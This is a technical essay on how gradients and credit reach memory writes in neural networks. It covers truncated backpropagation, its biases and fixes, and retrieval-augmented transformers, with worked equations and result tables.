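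The likely explanation is that the GRU gives information and credit a second route through time. If the policy gradient fails to teach the network where to write, backpropagation can still train the GRU to hold some of the facts in its own state. Gulcehre and colleagues found that recurrent controllers tended to learn solutions that ignored the memory, and they had to add a penalty to keep the controllers reading from rows they had written to. The feedforward controller has no such fallback, so it is the stricter test of whether the network learns to write, and discrete access mostly failed that test while soft access passed.

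Starting with soft access and moving gradually to discrete access recovered a good part of the loss. Switching a soft-trained network to discrete access only at test time gave 57.21%, so the network has to adapt to discrete access during training. Reducing noise with a baseline that depends on the input also helped. On a task where the network receives the pixels of a handwritten digit one by one in scrambled order, this baseline raised the discrete version's accuracy from 89.6% to 92.3%, close to the soft version's 93.4%. The discrete version also learned to copy, but it failed at associative recall, the task on which the NTM had learned to write summaries for later lookup.

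Two memory networks had lower errors than any of these models on the same questions, at 4.24% and 2.81%. Memory networks store every incoming fact unchanged and learn only how to retrieve it. Gulcehre and colleagues attributed the gap to the difficulty of learning what to write, but defended learned writes because an agent that runs for long enough cannot store everything. The DNC's best run, with an error of 3.8%, shows that learned writes could compete, although it was trained under different conditions. There was little to gain from learning what to write on short stories, where storing every fact is easy.

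### From rewritable memory to write-once memory

All of these results come from small networks on mostly synthetic tasks. The *transformer*, which has since come to dominate language modeling, has no erase operation and no head that learns where to write. For each token of text, a transformer layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys of the current and all earlier tokens, converts the scores into weights, and returns the weighted sum of the values. This is the NTM's content lookup with a different similarity measure. The storage policy is closer to that of the memory networks, because every token adds an entry and no entry changes.

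Tang and Xie (2026), in *Transformers are Stateless Differentiable Neural Computers*, formalize this resemblance. They define a "stateless" DNC whose controller carries nothing from step to step, whose memory only grows, and whose reads depend only on content, and they argue that a causal attention layer is exactly such a machine. Each attention head corresponds to a read head. The proof is flawed as written because it scores a token's key against the stored values, whereas a transformer scores a query against stored keys. The claim holds with a simple fix, in which each memory row stores both a key and a value, and the machine searches on the key and returns the value. The rows of the Dynamic Neural Turing Machine similarly combine an address with a content.

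In such a memory the gradient formula becomes very short. The write weight is 1 and there are no later erasures, so within one layer the direct gradient from a read at position $t$ to a value $v_\tau$ at an earlier position $\tau$ is just the attention weight:

$$\frac{\partial r_t}{\partial v_\tau} = \alpha_{t,\tau}.$$

With a read weight of 0.9, the write receives 0.9 of the gradient from the later read, compared with 0.36 for the half-erased NTM row, regardless of the distance between the two tokens. The model also doesn't have to learn which memory location to use, a problem the RL-NTM solved only on the simplest tasks.

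A transformer's memory grows with every token, and the network cannot revise it. Tang and Xie point out that a DNC can learn when to write, update, erase or reuse a row, whereas a transformer cannot, and it keeps nothing from one segment of text to the next. Engineers compensate with retrieval systems, caches and attention windows, managing by hand a memory that a DNC would learn to manage. Tang and Xie propose giving transformers selective writes and a differentiable erase. Discrete writes trained by reward have returned in language-model agents that edit a text memory. In a plain transformer, a later loss can train an earlier write only if both fall within the same training sequence.

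## Truncated backpropagation and writes that are read after the window closes

A robot's control loop has no natural end at which to backpropagate, and a game episode of a few minutes can run to thousands of steps, so engineers train recurrent agents on blocks of consecutive steps. *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning with Memoroids* (2024) calls this method, truncated backpropagation through time, the de facto standard for memory models in both supervised and reinforcement learning. The memory's contents persist across blocks, but the gradient from a read stops at the start of the block containing it and doesn't reach writes made in earlier blocks.

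### Credit by position in a block

Truncation with a window of $L$ steps drops the gradient from the future at every $L$-th step. To see what that removes, let $s_t$ be the state (store included) and $\ell_t$ the loss at step $t$, and write the full gradient as a sum over pairs of steps, with a write at $t$ and a loss at $u$:

$$g = \sum_t \sum_{u \ge t} \frac{\partial \ell_u}{\partial s_u}\,\frac{\partial s_u}{\partial s_t}\,\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial \theta}.$$

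Truncation keeps the pairs that fall in the same block and deletes the others.

A write at position $j$ of an $L$-step block gets credit for its effects on the $L - j$ later steps in that block. With $L = 20$, the first write gets credit for 19 later steps and the last write for none. The average is $(L-1)/2$, or 9.5 steps.

Truncation discounts delayed effects even when the delay is shorter than the window. A read that comes $d$ steps after a write falls in the same block for $L - d$ of the write's $L$ possible positions. If the timing of writes is independent of the block boundaries, the fraction of that read's gradient that reaches the write is $1 - d/L$ on average. With a window of 20, this average is 75% for a read 5 steps later, 25% for a read 15 steps later, and zero for a read 20 or more steps later.

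Schiller and Müller (2026), in *Truncated backpropagation through time induces a two-sided gradient turnpike property*, find that if the influence of one state on later states decays exponentially, the error in a step's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially with its distance from both edges of the block. Contributions from steps near the end omit later losses, and those from steps near the beginning may be based on an inaccurate starting state. They propose computing gradients over a long block and using only the contributions from its middle, which requires extra computation for steps whose contributions are discarded.

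Another option is to give every loss its own window, so that a loss early in a block doesn't get a shorter one. *Training-Inference Consistent Segmented Execution for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) defines an objective in which each segment's loss sends gradients back through at most $K$ state updates, with a stop-gradient on the state before them. With $K = 1$, the loss on the third segment trains the update made during the second segment but no earlier ones.

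### A window that trains in the wrong direction

Tallec and Ollivier built the *influence balancing* experiment to show that truncation can be worse than leaving a write untrained. They compare the task to choosing the daily dose of a drug whose effect changes over time.

Twenty-three simple agents stand in a row, each holding one number. At every step, each agent keeps half of its number, adds half of its right-hand neighbor's number, and adds a signal. The signal is $+\theta$ for the ten agents on the left and $-\theta$ for the thirteen on the right:

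$$s^k_{t+1} = \tfrac12 s^k_t + \tfrac12 s^{k+1}_t \pm \theta.$$

Training adjusts $\theta$ to bring the leftmost agent to 1, with a loss of $(s^1 - 1)^2/2$ at each step.

In the long run, each agent's new number equals its old one, so $s^k = s^{k+1} \pm 2\theta$. The last agent settles at $-2\theta$. Adding the terms from right to left gives $2(10 - 13)\theta = -6\theta$ for the first agent, so the correct answer is $\theta = -1/6$.

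In the short run, raising $\theta$ has the opposite effect. The nearest negative agent is eleventh in the row, and its signal needs ten steps to reach the first agent. Applying one unit of $\theta$ at a single step adds a total of 20 to the first agent's number, summed over later steps, at an average delay of 10 steps. It also subtracts a total of 26, at an average delay of 33 steps. The discount $1 - d/L$ now gives the effect that the truncated gradient registers, provided the agents have settled and the block is long enough to hold nearly all of these delays:

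$$20\left(1 - \frac{10}{L}\right) - 26\left(1 - \frac{33}{L}\right) = -6 + \frac{658}{L}.$$

| Window | Registered effect of $\theta$ on the first agent | Training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +5.5 | Diverged |
| 100 | +0.58 | Diverged |
| 200 | −2.71 | Converged |
| No truncation | −6 | n/a |

A window of 10 steps is too short for the formula. It contains only positive effects, which average 5.5. The sign is wrong for every window up to 109 steps.

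Suppose training starts at $\theta = 0$, where the first agent settles at 0, below its target. With a window of 10, the gradient wrongly implies that increasing $\theta$ raises the first agent's value, so the program increases $\theta$. At $\theta = 0.1$ the first agent settles at $-0.6$. The error has grown from 1 to 1.6, so the next update is larger and still in the wrong direction. Tallec and Ollivier point out that lowering the learning rate slows the divergence but doesn't prevent it.

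A window of 100 fails, even though a signal can cross the whole row in 23 steps, because losses early in each block cover too little history. The gradient from a loss at step 30 of a block reaches back only 30 steps, and over any range up to 40 steps the positive effects dominate. If every loss had its own window of 50 steps, the registered effect would be about $-4.8$, which has the right sign.

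Something similar could happen in an agent's memory. Suppose an agent overwrites an old entry with something it needs for the next few steps, but needs the old entry much later. With a short window, the gradient reflects the benefit of overwriting but not the later loss it caused, so training reinforces a write that hurts later performance.

In *Streaming Recurrent Memory*, Elsayed, Pham and Mahmood (2026) looked for this kind of conflict in a small recurrent memory. They compared the direction of the most recent step's contribution to the gradient, which is all that a one-step window uses, with the direction of the sum of the earlier contributions, which the window omits. For the weights that determine what the network writes, the two directions were usually nearly unrelated and occasionally opposed, so a one-step gradient in these networks was mostly uninformative about writing and occasionally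 harmful. The two directions were rarely opposed for the parameters that control how fast the memory decays.

### Repairing the gradient

Tallec and Ollivier remove the bias by cutting the gradient path at random, with probability $c$ between each step and the next. When the path is not cut, they multiply the gradient by $1/(1-c)$, so the average factor is 1. In the memory cell from the first section, a charge at step 5 contributes $-8$ to the gradient of a write at step 1. With $c = 0.2$, the path stays uncut across all four gaps 41% of the time, and the charge then contributes $-19.5$. Otherwise it contributes nothing, so the average is still $-8$.

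Random truncation makes the gradient noisy, and the noise grows quickly with the delay. With a constant cut probability of $c = 0.02$, which gives windows of 50 steps on average, a gradient that travels 500 steps arrives about once in 24,000 tries, at 24,000 times its proper size. To limit this noise, Tallec and Ollivier lower the chance of a cut the longer the program has gone without one. On the influence balancing task, all five of their runs converged with an average window of only 16 steps. A small character-level language model improved only slightly, with a test error of 1.40 bits per character compared with 1.43 for a fixed window of the same average length.

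Aicher, Foti and Fox (2019), in *Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias*, keep the bias but measure it. Let $\phi_k$ be the size of the gradient of a loss with respect to the state $k$ steps earlier. They assume that beyond some lag $\tau$, the average $\phi_k$ shrinks by at least a factor $\beta < 1$ with each further step. For a window $K \ge \tau$, the bias is then at most

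$$M\,\mathbb{E}[\phi_\tau]\,\frac{\beta^{K-\tau}}{1-\beta},$$

where $M$ bounds the direct effect of the parameters on the state. If $\beta$ is 0.9, each additional 22 steps shrink this bound tenfold. If $\beta$ is 0.99, it takes 229 steps.

Aicher and colleagues periodically run a long backward pass, estimate $\beta$, and pick the shortest window that keeps the estimated bias below a chosen fraction of the true gradient. As long as that fraction is below 1, the average gradient cannot point against the true one, which rules out the failure in influence balancing. But the guarantee depends on the decay assumption, which a good memory violates. In a store that copies its content unchanged, the gradient doesn't decay at all. The long pass also can't detect a read that comes after the steps it covers. When the required window is too long, they use the longest one they can run and give up the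 guarantee.

*Real-time recurrent learning* avoids the backward pass altogether. As it runs, the program maintains a table $S_t$ of how the current state depends on every parameter, and updates it at each step:

$$S_t = \frac{\partial s_t}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial s_t}{\partial s_{t-1}}\,S_{t-1}.$$

In the memory cell, the write at step 1 sets $S$ to 2, because the store holds $2w$. The store then copies its content from each step to the next, so $S$ is still 2 at step 5, where the loss has a slope of $-4$. Multiplying the two gives the gradient, $-8$, without any saved history. There is no window, so the delay between the write and the read can be as long as the run.

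However, the table is very large. A fully connected network of $n$ units has about $n^2$ weights, so the table has about $n^3$ entries and updating it takes on the order of $n^4$ operations per step. For a thousand units, that is a billion entries and a trillion operations. Elsayed and colleagues explain that the method becomes practical when each unit depends only on its own past, but that stacking layers removes this saving. In practice, programs then leave out how a lower layer's output depends on that layer's own parameters and past, so the gradient is no longer exact. The method is also exact only while the parameters stay fixed, and an agent that learns at every step keeps changing them.

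*Synthetic gradients* replace the term that truncation drops with a prediction. A second network receives the state at the end of a block and predicts the gradient that later blocks would send back. When the next block finishes, the program computes the gradient at that block's start and trains the predictor on the result. For the memory cell, the predictor would have to learn the function $m - 6$. It would then output $-4$ when the store holds 2, and the write would receive its full gradient across the cut. The method requires an additional network and adds a new source of bias, because a wrong prediction trains the write in a wrong direction. The predictor also has to learn about long delays one block at a time, through a chain of its own predictions.

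*Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) also uses many training updates to cover a long delay. Its one-step objective trains a network to predict each memory state from the previous one, so each update passes information one step back in the sequence, and $T$ updates pass it $T$ steps back. When this objective also trained the memory representation, the method solved a recall task even without a direct path from the stored item to the answer.

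### Sending credit along memory reads

The methods so far treat every step between a write and its read alike. A memory with distinct entries allows a shortcut, because the program has a record of which entry the agent read and when the agent wrote it.

*Context-Driven Incremental Compression for Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies truncated backpropagation to a chatbot that keeps a compressed memory for each thread of a conversation. At every turn, the system retrieves the relevant memories, answers, and rewrites the memory that matches best. In training, the gradient from the answer's loss reaches that best-matching memory, no matter how many turns ago the system wrote it. The gradient stops there, so if the system has revised a memory ten times, only the last revision receives a gradient. Other retrieved memories influence the answer but receive no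 gradient, and neither does the best match if it is too weak.

Temporal Value Transport does something comparable for reward. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in three phases. The agent first has a few seconds to find a colored square in a small maze, then collects apples for 30 seconds, and finally earns 10 points if it picks the matching color from four. Finding the square brings no immediate reward. With a discount of 0.96 per step, 30 seconds at 15 steps a second reduce the final reward to about a hundred-millionth of its value. Without discounting, variation in the apple reward, about 25 points from episode to episode, obscures the final reward.

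The agent writes one memory row per step, so each row has a date. When the agent reads strongly from memory at step $t'$, the program takes its prediction of future reward just after the read, $\hat V_{t'+1}$, and adds part of it to the reward of each sufficiently old step:

$$r_t \leftarrow r_t + \alpha\,w_{t'}[t]\,\hat V_{t'+1}.$$

Here $w_{t'}[t]$ is the read weight on the row from step $t$, and $\alpha$ is a discount for the jump. If $\alpha$ is 0.9 and the agent predicts 10 points with half of its read weight on the moment it saw the square, that moment receives 4.5 points. Ordinary discounted learning then teaches the agent to look for the square.

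Of the agents that Hung and colleagues compared, only the one with value transport learned to do this. It also learned to pick up a key that would open a door half a minute later. Information from the first phase doesn't help the agent act at the door, but remembering whether it had the key helped it predict its reward, and reading that memory was enough to send value back to the first phase.

These experiments backpropagated through whole episodes, so value transport compensated for discounting and noisy reward rather than for a short window. Value transport also trained the action of looking at the square, while a separate loss for reconstructing the agent's observations trained the agent's encoding of them. The method can only credit what the agent later reads, and it sometimes credits reads unrelated to the reward. On ordinary tasks that don't need long-term credit assignment, the agent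 did about as well with value transport as without it, and slightly worse on one.

### Why short windows often suffice

Truncation is much less of a problem than it would be if each write had to be learned separately, because a recurrent network uses the same weights to write at every step. If some reads come soon after their writes, the gradient from those reads also trains the network to make writes that are read much later. In the memory cell, suppose that writing has no penalty, the delay varies between 1 and 100 steps, and the window is 20 steps. The short delays alone can teach the controller to store 6, which is also the correct value for the long delays.

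This works if the training data contain short delays, the same content is useful early and late, and the store retains it. The first condition fails in tasks where every read comes after the window closes, and the second fails in influence balancing.

A network can also fail on long sequences for reasons unrelated to credit assignment. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) split long texts into chunks and passed the state from each chunk to the next without a gradient. The networks then kept working on sequences longer than their training chunks. A method that exposes a network to realistic starting states without processing long sequences did about as well. The paper concludes that the network mainly needs to encounter the range of states that arise in long runs. Text prediction is a lenient test because it often depends only on recent words, but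 the methods also helped on three tasks that require long context.

### Unroll length in recurrent-memory transformers

A *recurrent-memory transformer* processes a long input in segments and passes a few memory vectors from each segment to the next. Its *unroll length* is the number of segments in the backward pass. In *Recurrent Memory Transformer* (2022), longer unrolls greatly improved predictions, but with larger memories they made training unstable or exceeded the hardware's limits. *HMT* (2024) found that the same design got worse when unrolled beyond five segments, and attributed this to vanishing and exploding gradients. Its own model, which retrieves from a bank of past memories, continued to improve.

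*Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) shows how much a language model can gain from passing gradients back to its memory writes. The model stores a vector for each sentence and reads these vectors later. Cutting the gradient altogether at the moment of writing left the model able to read its memory, but the loss on later sentences could no longer improve what it wrote. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 29.8 to 35.0, while training sped up from 21 to 24 steps a second.

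The most surprising ablation comes from robotics. *μVLA* (2026) adds 64 memory vectors to a pretrained model that controls a robot arm from camera images and instructions, and changes only how training treats the memory. The models trained on five tasks. Two of them show the robot a cue, such as a color, that disappears before the robot has to act on it. Success rates were:

| Memory and training | Remember a color | Remember a shape and color | Average of five tasks |
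|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| Window of 1 step | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Window of 2 steps | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Window of 8 steps | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Memory as a running average, no gradient | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| No memory, first image always visible | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

With a window of 2, a write receives gradient from at most one later step, but the robot does almost as well as one that can always see the first image. This is probably because the model rewrites its memory at every step. Gradient from one step ahead can train it to carry the color from one step to the next, and repeating that operation carries the color through the whole episode. With a window of 1, no gradient from later losses reaches the write, so the model can use only what its memory happens to retain.

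A window of 8 may do so much worse than a window of 2 because longer chains of derivatives are harder to train through, as *HMT* also found, and because it gives fewer updates for the same data. Truncation bias can't explain the drop, since the longer window omits less of the gradient. The size of the drop is uncertain because the table doesn't include the spread over repeated training runs.

### Writes that need no credit from later reads

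If a later read can't train a write, a designer can choose the write rule in advance and leave it untrained. Elsayed and colleagues do this in an agent that learns from each observation as it arrives and stores no history. The agent writes every input to a memory matrix under a key computed from the current input, the previous input and a clock, using fixed random projections. Training adjusts how the agent reads the memory, for which a one-step gradient is exact, and how quickly the memory decays.

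In a maze task, the agent sees several pairs of a symbol and a direction, waits, and then has to turn in the direction paired with one of the symbols. With eight pairs, it succeeded more than 99% of the time, compared with 63% for a recurrent network that learns its writes. Making the agent's write weights trainable worsened recall. With fixed writes, however, the agent stores everything, so its entries interfere more as they accumulate, and it cannot learn what to erase.

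DeepMind's agent MERLIN learns what to write to memory from signals other than later reads. Wayne, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent*, trained it with a window of 20 steps, or 1.3 seconds, on tasks that lasted up to six minutes. They note that the window was 0.36% of the longest task. The delays between writes and reads were shorter than the full episode, but some still exceeded the window. In one task, the agent passes two objects in a maze, walks down a long corridor collecting apples, and then must choose the side of the maze that holds one of the objects. MERLIN learned this task, although the walk took longer than 20 steps. Comparison agents that learned their memory from reward alone chose at random.

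At every step, MERLIN compresses what it observes into a short vector and writes that vector to a new row of memory. Three kinds of loss train the compression:

- Reconstruction losses require the vector to reproduce the image, the agent's own motion, its last action and reward, and any text instruction.
- A divergence penalty keeps the vector close to what the agent predicted before the observation arrived.
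- A return loss requires the vector to predict future reward.

The policy, which chooses the actions, only reads the memory, and a stop-gradient prevents the policy loss from changing what the agent writes. Reward therefore affects the writes only through the return loss. The target for this loss is the sum of the discounted rewards inside the window and a prediction of the return after it, so training favors storing information about reward in the near future. The loss provides no signal that a particular read needed a particular detail minutes later.

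Wayne and colleagues also tested whether such credit would have helped. On a navigation task, they separately switched on or off the gradients from the policy to the compressed vectors, from the policy to the memory, and from the memory to the vectors it holds. None of these changes made an obvious difference. A window ten times longer improved the comparison agents on some tasks but not on the six-minute task, and they never matched MERLIN.

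Truncation does not explain all of those agents' failures. They also failed at a card-matching game in which the window covered the entire 24-move episode. Hung and colleagues saw the same pattern in an easier version of their color task, where the agent sees the square without having to look for it. Even with gradients running through whole episodes, an agent with external memory did worse without a reconstruction loss than with one. In both experiments, a gradient path ran from the later reward back to the write, but the policy gradient was too weak a signal to teach the agents how to encode an image.

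MERLIN is therefore good evidence that reads learned within a short window can work across long delays. It provides little evidence about whether a read after the window closes can train a write, because its writes didn't depend on such training. Compressing every observation also works best when the memory has room for all of them. The six-minute task runs for 5,400 steps and the memory has 1,350 rows, so MERLIN has to overwrite most of what it stores. It replaces the row it has read least, using a fixed rule that isn't trained by gradients.

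## Retrieval stores that gradients do not enter

A language model partway through a long proof may need a definition from 20,000 tokens back, which is farther than engineers usually backpropagate. A *retrieval store* holds a large record outside the current computation, either the model's past activations or a collection of documents, and returns only the few entries that best match a query. In most designs, gradients from a later loss can train the query but not the entries.

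### From a cache to a searchable memory

The idea goes back to truncated backpropagation, which Dai, Yang and colleagues carried over to transformers in *Transformer-XL* (2019). A transformer layer computes a vector, the hidden state, for every token. Transformer-XL caches the hidden states of the previous segment of text so that the current segment can attend to them. The survey *Efficient Transformers* (2020) gives equations for one layer, which in simplified notation are

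$$\tilde h = \bigl[\operatorname{sg}(h_{\text{previous}}),\; h_{\text{current}}\bigr], \qquad q = h_{\text{current}}W_q, \quad k = \tilde h\,W_k, \quad v = \tilde h\,W_v,$$

where sg is the stop-gradient and the brackets join the two segments end to end.

This stop-gradient leaves part of the write trainable. The current weights compute the keys and values from the cached hidden states, so a loss on the current segment can still change $W_k$ and $W_v$, but not how the lower layers processed the previous segment. The *Recurrent Memory Transformer*, built on Transformer-XL's code, removes the stop-gradient.

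Wu, Rabe and colleagues (2022), in *Memorizing Transformers*, went the other way, with a much larger store and no gradient into it at all. Their model reads a document in order, 512 tokens per training step. After each step, it appends the keys and values from one layer, usually the ninth of twelve, to an external memory, and it drops the oldest pairs when the memory is full. At the next step, every token's query searches the memory for its *nearest neighbors*, the 32 stored keys that match it best. The search is approximate and finds about 90% of the true best matches. The layer converts the 32 scores into weights and sums the corresponding values to get a result $V_m$. Ordinary attention over the current text gives a second result, $V_c$, and a learned gate blends them:

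$$V = g\,V_m + (1-g)\,V_c, \qquad g = \sigma(b).$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and each attention head has its own $b$. During training, most heads came to rely almost entirely on the memory.

A loss that depends on $V_m$ sends gradients to the gate and the query, but none to the stored keys and values. The model still learns to write, because the same weights produce keys and values for attention within the current 512 tokens, where gradients flow. By the rule from the previous section, a write gets credit for about 80% of the reads that come 100 tokens later and for none that come 512 or more tokens later, although the store can hold 262,000 tokens.

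### What the stop-gradient saves

Keys and values depend on the model's weights, which change at every training step, so backpropagating into the memory would mean recomputing every entry at every step. For a memory of 65,000 tokens, the program would have to process 128 extra blocks of 512 tokens to train on one block. With the gradient blocked, it can reuse the entries from earlier steps. In a model with about 200 million parameters, Wu and colleagues measured 0.2 seconds per step without the memory, 0.25 with a memory of 8,000 tokens and 0.6 with 65,000. They reached a memory size of 262,000 tokens on a single processor.

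On mathematics papers, a model with 8,000 tokens of memory had a perplexity of 2.37, and fine-tuning it with 262,000 tokens of memory lowered this to 2.26. The model mostly looked up rare words, such as names, citations and functions. In a collection of formal proofs, when predicting the name of Markov's inequality at token 29,721, it retrieved the relevant passage from token 8,088. Wu and colleagues checked ten predictions of lemma names by hand, and in eight the model had found the body of the right lemma. Gradients had trained the model's writes to memory only on uses within 512 tokens. That was probably enough because a definition is useful in much the same way soon after it appears and 20,000 tokens later.

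Wu and colleagues concluded that "having a differentiable memory is not as important as one might suspect." Their evidence is a comparison between an ordinary transformer with 2,048 tokens of context and one with 512 tokens of context plus 1,536 in memory:

| Text | Perplexity, 2,048 tokens of context | Perplexity, 512 tokens plus 1,536 in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics papers | 2.69 | 2.61 |
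| Books | 12.37 | 12.50 |
| Web articles | 14.81 | 14.97 |
| Code | 2.22 | 2.20 |
| Formal proofs | 2.39 | 2.33 |

The memory model does better on three of the five, even though its memory serves only one layer. But its average token also has more earlier text available. In the other model, the first tokens in a 2,048-token block have almost nothing before them, so the average token has about 1,024 earlier tokens available. In the memory model, once the memory is full, the average token has 256 earlier tokens in its block and 1,536 in memory, for a total of 1,792. The comparison shows that a detached memory is useful, but not how much better it would be with gradients.

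### Stale entries and colliding keys

Stored entries become *stale* during training because their keys were produced by older weights than the ones that produce the current queries. At 512 tokens per step, the oldest entry in a full memory of 65,000 tokens is 128 updates old, and in a memory of 262,000 tokens it is 512 updates old. Wu and colleagues rescale all keys and queries to a common length, so old and new keys can still drift apart in direction but not in size. Training from scratch with a large memory sometimes gave worse results than training with 8,000 tokens and enlarging the memory afterward, and they suggest staleness as a possible cause. Staleness occurs only during training, since the weights stay fixed once the model is in use.

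Whether to let entries go stale and whether to block their gradient are separate choices. A program could recompute the entries with current weights and still block the gradient. This would remove the staleness, but the writes would still receive no credit.

The cost of missing credit is easiest to see in the keys. Let $\alpha_i$ be the read weight on entry $i$, $v_i$ its value and $r = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$ the result of the read. If the loss has slope $G$ with respect to $r$, its slope with respect to the matching score of entry $i$ is

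$$\alpha_i\,G\,(v_i - r).$$

Suppose a store holds the values 6 and 0 under identical keys, and the right answer is 6. Any query matches both keys equally, so the read returns 3. With a loss of $(r-6)^2/2$, $G$ is $-3$, and the slopes for the two scores are $-4.5$ and $+4.5$. If gradients enter the store, training moves the key for 6 toward the query and the key for 0 away from it, which separates the entries. If gradients stop at the store, only the query can change, but the two contributions to its gradient cancel because the keys are identical, so training the reader can't correct the result.

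Training within short blocks does little to prevent such collisions, because a key only has to stand out from the other keys in its own block. In *Focused Transformer*, Tworkowski, Staniszewski and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by giving a standard transformer access to text from $d$ documents, only one of which was the current document. About $1/d$ of the attention went to that document, no better than chance. They call this the *distraction issue*.

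### Letting gradients into the previous context

The Focused Transformer also searches a large memory at inference, but at each training step it computes keys and values for the previous block of the document with the current weights. One layer attends to these keys and values, and gradients flow back through them. Training can also include blocks from unrelated documents, to push the keys of different documents apart.

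A model trained on short documents can retrieve accurately from a much longer memory. Tworkowski and colleagues trained a model on 512-token documents in a synthetic task that required looking up values in a dictionary. The model still answered more than 92% of queries correctly with 16 million tokens in memory.

To isolate the effect of the gradient, they trained both designs on books with only the previous block as memory and no unrelated documents. The perplexities were:

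| Block length | Focused Transformer | Memorizing Transformer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 14.18 | 14.68 | 0.50 |
| 1,024 | 14.17 | 14.46 | 0.29 |
| 2,048 | 14.11 | 14.43 | 0.32 |

A block length of 512 with gradients gave better predictions than a block length of 2,048 without them. Tworkowski and colleagues don't report repeated runs for this comparison, but they found a standard deviation of only 0.002 over three runs on mathematics papers, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference.

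Other differences between the two designs are harder to rule out as causes of the gap. The Focused Transformer has no gate and treats retrieved entries like any others in the same attention operation. This probably doesn't matter, because Memorizing Transformers with and without the gate performed equally well. The Focused Transformer also has no stale entries. Tworkowski and colleagues never tested staleness on its own, but a memory that holds only the previous block should be just one update out of date, so staleness probably has little effect here. The gradient therefore likely accounts for most of the gap, though a run with fresh entries and a stop-gradient would settle the question.

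On mathematics papers, the same gradient was worth much less. These are perplexities for models tested with 128,000 tokens of context:

| Memory during training | No gradient | Gradient | Gradient, with an unrelated document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 2.195 | 2.187 | 2.171 |
| 4,000 tokens | n/a | 2.152 | 2.148 |
| 8,000 tokens | 2.168 | n/a | n/a |
| 16,000 tokens | 2.164 | n/a | n/a |
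| 32,000 tokens | 2.166 | n/a | n/a |

At 2,000 tokens, the gradient improves perplexity by 0.008. Extending the detached memory to 16,000 tokens improves it by 0.031, so the longer detached memory beats the 2,000-token differentiable one. But even without unrelated documents, a differentiable memory of 4,000 tokens beats every detached memory in the table. There is no detached run at 4,000 tokens, but since no detached memory got below a perplexity of 2.164, the gradient's advantage at that length is probably at least 0.012.

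The two approaches also work well in sequence. Tworkowski and colleagues trained a model for 499,000 steps with gradients into the previous block, then for 1,000 steps with a long detached memory. This model reached a lower perplexity than one trained with the detached memory for all 500,000 steps. The writes learned from short delays transferred to the long memory, and the reader adapted quickly.

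Giving more layers access to the past can make up for much of what a single layer loses without gradients, so it is easy to credit the gradient with too much. Tworkowski and colleagues fine-tuned several models on web text and tested them on code with 2,000 tokens of context. The Focused Transformer had a perplexity of 6.72 and the Memorizing Transformer 8.10. Transformer-XL blocks the gradient, as the Memorizing Transformer does, but gives every layer access to the previous segment. Its perplexity was 6.85, and on books it did slightly better than the Focused Transformer.

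### Stores of documents

When the store is a collection of documents, people wrote the content and training does not change it. Training can still change how the system finds a document and how it uses the text. A *key encoder* turns each document into a vector for the search, a *query encoder* does the same for the request, and the *reader* is the language model that uses the retrieved documents.

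The simplest such system is kNN-LM, which Khandelwal and colleagues introduced in 2019. As *MLP Memory* (2025) describes it, a pretrained language model runs once over a body of text and stores a pair for every position: its own representation of the preceding text as the key, and the token that came next as the value. To predict a token, the system finds the stored contexts nearest to the current one and mixes their next tokens with the model's own prediction:

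$$p(w) = \lambda\,p_{\text{neighbors}}(w) + (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{model}}(w).$$

If $\lambda$, the weight on the neighbors' prediction, is 0.25, then a correct token with a probability of 0.8 under the neighbors and 0.2 under the model has a probability of 0.35 under the mixture. Reading from the store sends no gradient to any part of the system.

REALM and RAG, both from 2020, do learn from what they retrieve. Choosing a document is discrete, but the probability of choosing it is smooth. Let the retriever pick document $z$ for input $x$ with a probability $p(z \mid x)$ that depends on a score $s_z$, the dot product of the query vector and the document's key. The reader then gives the correct answer $y$ the probability $p(y \mid x, z)$. Training maximizes the log-probability of the answer, summed over the retrieved documents, and the slope with respect to each score is

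$$\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial s_z} = p(z \mid x)\left(\frac{p(y \mid x, z)}{p(y \mid x)} - 1\right).$$

Suppose two documents are equally likely, and the reader gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 with the first and 0.2 with the second. The overall probability is 0.5, and the slopes are $+0.3$ and $-0.3$. Training raises the first document's score and lowers the second's, without labels for which documents are relevant. The gradient then continues into the query encoder and, if the designers allow it, into the key encoder.

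RETRO, from 2022, leaves the retriever alone. A frozen encoder finds passages similar to the current text, and training teaches the language model to process those passages and attend to them. The four systems differ in which parts receive a gradient from the loss on a retrieved result:

| System | Stored content | Key encoder | Query encoder | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN-LM | No | No | No | No |
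| REALM | No | In pretraining, not in fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| RAG | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| RETRO | No | No | No | Yes |

Among these systems, only REALM learns anything about writing to memory from later reads, and it learns only which key to store each document under. Training its key encoder also reintroduces staleness. Each update leaves the stored keys slightly out of date, so the program has to re-encode the collection periodically.

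Later designers have mostly avoided that computation. *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation* (2025) notes that earlier work often fixes the index and freezes the key encoder. Its own method trains the encoder but has to pause training at regular intervals to rebuild the index. *CLaRa* (2025) stores documents as compressed vectors and keeps the compressor frozen, because re-indexing full documents throughout training would take too much computation. The answer loss trains the query encoder to predict what a relevant document contains.

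In all of these frozen stores, training adapts the reader to the writer but leaves the writer unchanged. LongMem takes the same approach with a model's own activations. According to *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026), it stores keys and values from a frozen language model, and a separate network, the SideNet, retrieves and combines them with the current text. Because the writer never changes, the stored entries never go stale.

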